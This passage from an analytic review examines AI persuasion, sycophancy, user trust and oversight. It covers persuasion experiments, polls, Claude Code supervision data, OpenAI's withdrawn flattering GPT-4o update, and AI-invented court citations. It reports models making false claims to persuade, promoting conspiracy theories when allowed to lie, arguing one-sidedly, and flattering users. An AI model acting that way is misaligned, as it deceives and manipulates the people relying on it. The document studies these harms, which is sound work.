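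Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points against 8.3). Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people often fear most, added less than half a point. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

The extra claims were less reliable. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when the most persuasive models received the instruction to use facts:

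| Share of claims rated accurate | Told to use facts and evidence | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, 69% more than the 9.4 points for the average combination. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, roughly seven times the average of 0.9.

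Models seem to persuade by producing a lot of relevant information, and to make more mistakes when they have to produce so much of it. The evidence suggests that the falsehoods themselves do not make them more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, the less accurate ones were not more persuasive either.

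Banning false claims might therefore make a chatbot only slightly less persuasive, and a model that never made a factual error could still be highly persuasive. An ordinary accuracy test may also reveal little about how accurate a model is when it argues to persuade. In these results, the share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4.5 is more than two years newer.

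### When persuasion is a failure

Changing someone's opinion is not harmful in itself. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which openly offers arguments and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits how a person reasons. A chatbot that presents accurate evidence against a conspiracy theory, as in the dialogues analysed in *Just the Facts* (2026), may be very persuasive without failing in any way.

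Persuading people with true facts can still be a failure if the facts are one-sided. Suppose there are ten equally strong facts for a policy and ten against it, and each should double or halve a person's odds of believing that the policy works. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all 20 should still be at 50%. If a chatbot mentions only five of the facts in favour, the same person should end at 97%, provided they don't know it has left anything out. Batista and Griffiths's sycophantic chatbot misleads its users in the same way, except that here the chatbot chooses which side to support.

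Hackenburg and colleagues' accuracy scores can't detect this kind of failure, and an average shift of nine points doesn't show how much of it the evidence justified. Comparing people who talk to a chatbot with people who only read the facts would help. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) includes both groups. Some participants read 15 fact-checked points about an attempted assassination of Donald Trump, while others discussed it with an AI.

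Because conspiracy theories are usually false, they make it easier to tell whether a chatbot is persuading people of something true or something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), researchers told several leading models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

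Accuracy therefore gave much more protection here than Hackenburg and colleagues' results would suggest. The subject may explain the difference, since a person can find plenty of true facts to argue for higher taxes but few to argue that a government staged a disaster. If so, a more accurate model will be worse at persuading people of outright falsehoods, but its one-sided arguments about contested questions will remain as effective as before.

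Hearing misleading arguments for a conspiracy theory also did little to make people spread it when they wrote mock social media posts, whereas conversations that debunked a theory improved the posts considerably.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven newer models with real political advertising. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American policies, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, conversations with a chatbot raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. Chen and colleagues took that estimate from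 an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote more than 600 words. The chatbots won partly because they had more time. Getting voters to discuss politics with a chatbot would also be much harder for a campaign than showing them a video. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results.

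In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. The two experiments can't show this by themselves. The same version of Grok 4 was tested in both, and its effect on the question of college fees fell from 18.8 points in the first to 12.0 in the second, where it always had to argue against the participant's existing view. The conclusion depends on an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which Claude 3.5 was no more persuasive than advertisements.

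Instructing the chatbots to use facts and evidence also did not consistently make them more persuasive. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers did not change people's opinions more, but those that urged people to act, such as by signing a petition, did. The chatbot may have suggested petitions because users were receptive, so the suggestions may not be what persuaded them. Still, chatbots can evidently persuade people by means other than giving them more facts.

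Different tests of persuasiveness rank AI models differently, which suggests that persuasiveness is not a single ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, mostly with another AI playing the person to persuade, and seven different models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

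Some of the disagreement comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game that involved tricking someone into saying a codeword. Leaving out refused or empty attempts raised the average correlation to 0.34. The type of task also seemed to matter. Results on the five tests of rational persuasion correlated fairly well with each other (0.56), and generally capable models tended to do better on most of them. Results on the three tests of manipulation hardly correlated (0.03).

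In one of these tests, models had to argue for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its replies. When it supported the claim instead, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model, so its overall success rate was about a third. In terms of the harm formula, it produced the failure less often, but listeners accepted the failure more often when it occurred. A model could score low on such a test because it can't mislead people or because it won't, and its unwillingness depends on safeguards that someone might remove.

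The listener was GPT-4.1-mini, so these percentages are weak evidence of how people would respond. The models in all these persuasion experiments were also told to persuade, so the results show more clearly what a political campaign or a fraudster could do with a chatbot than what happens when someone asks an ordinary chatbot an ordinary question.

### Whether trust makes these failures worse

The most direct test of trust is an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on imagined quarrels. They gave all 801 participants replies written by an AI but told half of them that a person had written the replies. People who thought the reply came from an AI trusted its author less, by 0.56 points for ability and 1.09 for integrity. Flattery raised each kind of trust by 0.68 points, so the AI label affected trust about as much as flattery did. Yet flattery made both groups feel about equally justified and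 unwilling to apologise. If trust were the main reason flattery works, the AI label should have weakened these effects.

Other results from the same research suggest a larger role for trust. Affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective and, in another experiment, on people with positive attitudes to AI. But these opinions were not randomly assigned, and people gave them after reading the reply, so accepting a flattering reply may have led them to call the adviser objective.

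Trust seems to matter more for whether people check a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, while a browser extension recorded which other pages they visited. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, rather than on the answer they were given. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Such trust would increase the harm from plain errors as well as from flattery.

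The same experiment varied the chatbot's manner, and people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. This is evidence that a friendly style can make people more likely to accept a false statement even when accuracy stays the same, although warmth is not the same as flattery.

Hackenburg et al. and Chen et al. varied the models and their instructions, but not how accurate people believed the models were. For persuasion, the closest test of perceived accuracy is still by Jones et al., whose chatbot argued for false answers. A record of being right made the chatbot more convincing when people got feedback, but made no clear difference when they didn't.

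There is better evidence that trust results from these failures. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the affirming model more and said they were more likely to return to it. In the conspiracy experiments, people whom the AI had tried to mislead found it more informative and reported more trust in AI afterwards than people whose false beliefs it had tried to correct. This trust may last, because users may never discover that an argument was one-sided or a compliment undeserved.

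If people act on those stated intentions, they will have more conversations with the models that flatter them most. Total harm would then grow even if people were no more likely to accept each flattering reply. However, these experiments measured the intention to return only with a rating at the end of a survey, and none tracked which chatbot people used the next month.

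## Surveys, usage records and reported harms

The worry that people trust AI too much is partly a worry that their trust is growing. Pollsters can test this by repeating a question a year or two later, and companies can see whether their users supervise AI less over time. Evidence about harm is much patchier, because some failures end up in public records and others are never noticed.

### Use has grown faster than trust

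Americans are using chatbots more. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About a quarter used chatbots every day. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, report that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year. Pew changed the wording of these questions in 2026, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but other pollsters also found growth.

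Pew also found a lot of distrust. Most people who didn't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracies as one of their reasons. But much of the distrust was of institutions. Two-thirds of adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. People with these doubts can still believe a chatbot's answers, for example about painkillers.

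For trust in the answers themselves, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) is more useful, because it repeated questions from a year earlier:

| Share of US adults who | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Trust it hardly ever | 24% | 27% |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
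| Say they have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |

Trust did not measurably change, given the 2026 survey's margin of error of 3.3 points, while use for research grew by more than a third. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Chetan Jaiswal comments that Americans are adopting AI "with deep hesitation, not deep trust".

The figures also show that many people use AI without trusting it much. Even if everyone who trusted AI most of the time had used it for research, that would account for only 21 of the 51 percentage points in 2026. At least 59% of the people who used it for research therefore didn't trust it most of the time. The same calculation for 2025 gives at least 41%. (Both are minimums, so the true share may not have risen.)

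Two more surveys, both by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, suggest that trust has grown. In 2024, about two-thirds of US adults were not very or not at all confident that AI chatbots and search results gave reliable and factual information (Fortune, 2024). In July and August 2026, the figure was 49% (AP-NORC, 2026). The drop of more than 15 points is far outside the margin of error of about four. Daily use of chatbots rose from 6% to 11% over the same two years.

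But few people have become very trusting. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 9% were extremely or very confident in AI information, so at least about half of the drop must reflect growth in the share who are somewhat confident. This may also explain why the two pollsters disagree. Someone who went from "not very confident" to "somewhat confident" could have told Quinnipiac both times that they trust AI "only some of the time". The pollsters may also disagree because AP-NORC's comparison starts earlier and trust rose mostly before April 2025.

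Together, the polls show that outright distrust has fallen, with little sign that strong trust has grown. Some increase in confidence is justified, given how far factual errors have fallen. The polls don't show whether confidence has grown faster than accuracy, and none of these questions measured whether people check AI answers. In the AP-NORC survey, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI information is accurate. People who find checking hard may skip it even when they don't trust the answer.

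Averages for all adults can also hide what happens among heavy users. A survey counts each adult once, but every answer a person gets from a chatbot is another chance of harm, and the 4% who told Pew that they use chatbots almost constantly must get a large share of the answers. In Quinnipiac's survey, about a quarter of people who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI trusted its information most of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Learning about AI might make people trust it, or people who trust it might learn more about it.

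New users also affect the averages. Suppose that 30 out of 100 adults use chatbots and half of them trust the answers. If another 20 adults start using chatbots and only a fifth of them trust the answers, trust among users falls from 50% to 38%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### How often people open the sources

Chatbots increasingly link to their sources, which gives users an easy way to check answers. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 asked about this in a survey that, according to the University of Oxford, covered almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, although Press Gazette notes that it did not rise in Britain or the United States. The Reuters Institute had found much faster growth in weekly use of generative AI for any purpose, from 18% to 34% in six countries between 2024 and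 2025.

According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of active users trust AI-generated news and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. The 4% is probably a share of everyone surveyed, including the nine in ten who get no news from a chatbot. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the survey report as saying that 42% of chatbot users "always or often click through", and since 10% of people use chatbots for news, that is about 4% of everyone.

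More than half of users don't often open the sources, but a large minority say they do. People may exaggerate how often they click, and some click to read more rather than to check. Others may check a claim by searching for it elsewhere. A single year's figure can't show whether checking is becoming rarer.

Opening a chatbot's sources helps readers catch factual errors more than selective omissions. A reader who clicks a link can discover that the article gives a different casualty figure. But if the chatbot picked five true facts that suit the reader's politics and left out five that don't, the links will only confirm the five it included.

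### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

People's behavior is better evidence of reliance than their survey answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without approval.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

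The increase in auto-approval may reflect growing reliance, because people let the agent act without looking at each step first. It doesn't measure how often they accept the agent's work, since someone who uses auto-approval may still read and test all the finished code. Manual approval isn't proof of review either, because a person may approve 50 commands in a row without reading any of them. Anthropic also points out that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked.

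The increase in interruptions looks like a change in how people supervise. A user who approves every command can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. After turning approvals off, the same user has to watch the agent and step in. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring actively. The Decoder considered the increase small, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since 9% is nearly twice 5% but still means that more than nine in ten turns run without an interruption.

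Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these proportions didn't vary with experience, interruptions to add context or correct something would rise from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9% as users gained experience. Experienced users could still catch a smaller share of errors if they set harder tasks on which the agent makes more than twice as many.

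It is harder to tell whether experience or better models caused the change. Anthropic's best evidence for experience concerns the agent's longest turns, not auto-approval. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The length rose smoothly, whereas it should have jumped with each release if better models had been the only cause. Anthropic attributes the smooth rise partly to heavy users building trust, along with more ambitious tasks and product improvements. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

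Auto-approval rises gradually with the number of sessions. This is consistent with growing trust, but also with two other explanations. People who found the agent unreliable probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group consists of those it suited. Newer models may also have been available by the time people reached 750 sessions. The data covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with that many sessions had averaged about five a day and reached the total months after joining. Comparing people with equal experience just before and just after a new release would separate these effects better.

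Figures from Anthropic's staff suggest that accuracy mattered as well. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less is sensible when an agent fails less, and the threshold model of checking predicts this drop whether or not staff also trusted the agent too much.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, so someone could still have undone most of the mistakes. Claude also classified these actions, without data on whether a person reviewed the work later.

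The records come from one company, which benefits when people give its product more freedom. They mostly concern programmers, whose tools can reveal many mistakes automatically, while someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband has no such test for the answer.

### An update that users liked

The best-documented case of deference in a widely used product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

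OpenAI traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on whether ChatGPT users had given replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

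The update also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reaction. OpenAI now calls that decision "the wrong call" and has promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release.

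This plausibly explains the composition effect. Users may give a thumbs-down to a statement they discover is false, so their feedback can help a company reduce factual errors. But it can also make deference more common, because users who enjoy being agreed with give a thumbs-up. Companies can correct for this once they measure deference, as OpenAI has said it will.

The episode provides little evidence about growing trust, because OpenAI attributes the model's increased deference to its training, not to people having stopped checking. OpenAI does not estimate how many people acted on the flattery or were harmed by it. The company noticed the problem within days, probably because the flattery was conspicuous, and a subtler change might have lasted much longer.

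OpenAI also says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. By March 2026, 15% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll had asked AI for personal advice and 20% for medical advice. Quinnipiac hadn't asked about either in 2025, so the poll doesn't show whether such use grew. If it did, deference can cause a larger share of the harm without any change in the models or in trust, because more conversations are about subjects on which people want agreement.

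### Invented citations in court

Courts keep the best public record of factual errors that people failed to catch. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of legal decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few cases where a court discussed the use of AI without confirming it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

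*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions from that year. By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported a rise from two or three cases a month, before Charlotin began the project, to about five a day.

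Although the running total can only go up, the number of new cases has started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth quarter so far. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

If he is right, this is the composition effect outside the laboratory, with factual errors becoming rarer even as more lawyers use AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If use among everyone who files court documents had also grown by a fifth between the first and third quarters, a 19% fall in cases would mean about a third fewer cases per user.

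The fall is less certain than it looks, though. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves 944 from earlier years, a third more than the 712 in the database at the end of December. Charlotin evidently keeps finding older cases, and some of the decline in recent quarters may disappear as he adds cases from those quarters. Courts also take time to rule, so one quarter's decisions partly reflect documents filed in the previous quarter.

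British figures show no decline yet. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases on 3 September. Eight weeks later, his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100. These numbers are small, and a tracker can grow because people have started sending in cases.

A fall in the number of cases could also have causes other than better models. Lawyers may check more carefully after seeing colleagues fined, and they now have free software that looks up whether a cited case exists. More checking would lower the acceptance rate, whereas a trust effect would raise it. Judges may also be writing about the problem less now that it is familiar.

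The kind of error also matters, because some are much easier to catch. Hicks explains that a simple lookup exposes a case that doesn't exist, but only a careful reader will notice that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for. If the AI concedes something the client could have won, only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute will notice. Hicks cites a test in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

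Some judges think the mix of errors is already changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US appeals court as saying in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law". But invented cases were still the most common type in the period to December 2025, according to Social Science Space (2026). In early May 2026, 48 of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database listed an error type. Of those 48, 42 included something that the AI had made up entirely, and the other six consisted solely of false quotations or misstated cases. Lawyers were responsible for four of those six, although they accounted for only 17 of the 48. Lawyers may now be checking that cases exist without reading them.

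The consequences in those 50 cases were mostly modest. Many people received only a warning, and ten entries list a monetary penalty, the largest being $17,200. A few cases had more serious consequences, including one in which a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on sources that didn't exist.

Growing trust doesn't explain all of these mistakes. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who was told that he had cited an invented precedent, promised that it wouldn't happen again, and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". Because he already had good reason to distrust his source, haste or carelessness seems a more likely cause than trust in AI.

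### What the records leave out

A record of harm depends on more than how often models fail. In the terms of the harm formula, with $f$ for how often a failure occurs and $a$ for how often users accept it,

$$\text{recorded cases} = \text{number of answers} \times f \times a \times r$$

where $r$ is the share of accepted failures that somebody notices and writes down. The first factor alone can reverse a trend, as it did for the review agency in *Flow-by-Flow*: if errors per answer halve while use triples, total errors rise by half.

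The example below adds a second failure, deference, whose frequency doesn't change. For simplicity, it assumes that users act on every faulty answer. It also assumes that one in a hundred factual errors reaches a public record, compared with one in ten thousand deferential answers.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Factual errors | 40,000 (4%) | 60,000 (2%) |
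| Deferential answers | 20,000 (2%) | 60,000 (2%) |
| Recorded factual errors | 400 | 600 |
| Recorded deferential answers | 2 | 6 |

Deference grows from a third of the failures to half. The public record, however, would consist almost entirely of factual errors in both years, and the number recorded would rise even though the model had become twice as accurate. If journalists and judges also paid more attention, so that one factual error in fifty was recorded, the later year's count would be 1,200, three times the earlier year's.

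Use probably hasn't tripled in the time it took errors to halve. In the AP-NORC surveys, the share of people who use chatbots daily grew 1.8-fold in two years, and in the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, weekly use of generative AI grew 1.9-fold in one year. At that rate of growth, halving the error rate would leave the total number of errors roughly unchanged. But each person may also be asking more questions, which would raise the total. According to a later study by Anthropic, Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent.

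The difference in $r$ is the bigger obstacle to ranking the failures. An invented citation is unusually easy to identify. In a lawsuit, the other side has a motive to look it up, anyone can confirm that it doesn't exist, and a judge may then describe it in a public decision. Even experts miss errors when nobody has that motive. Fortune describes a study of invented references that biomedical researchers had not noticed in their own papers.

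Deference can also harm people in court, but that harm may go unrecorded. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they should sue their landlord, and it assures them that they have a strong case when they don't. If it also invents a precedent, the lawsuit may end up in Charlotin's database as a factual error. If every citation is real, the person loses and nothing in the decision shows that a chatbot encouraged them.

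Counting lawsuits against AI companies over chatbots that validated a delusion or a dangerous plan would not fill this gap, because the count would capture some of the worst harm from deference and almost none of the ordinary kind. The person suing has to show what the chatbot wrote and that they would otherwise have acted differently, and few people would do that over anything short of a grave injury. A new lawsuit is also an allegation, whereas most cases in Charlotin's database rest on a court's finding. The count would also rise whenever publicity led more families to look through old conversations.

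When a chatbot wrongly reassures people, most of them have nothing to report. Someone who never apologised to their sister because a chatbot told them they were in the right may think they got good advice.
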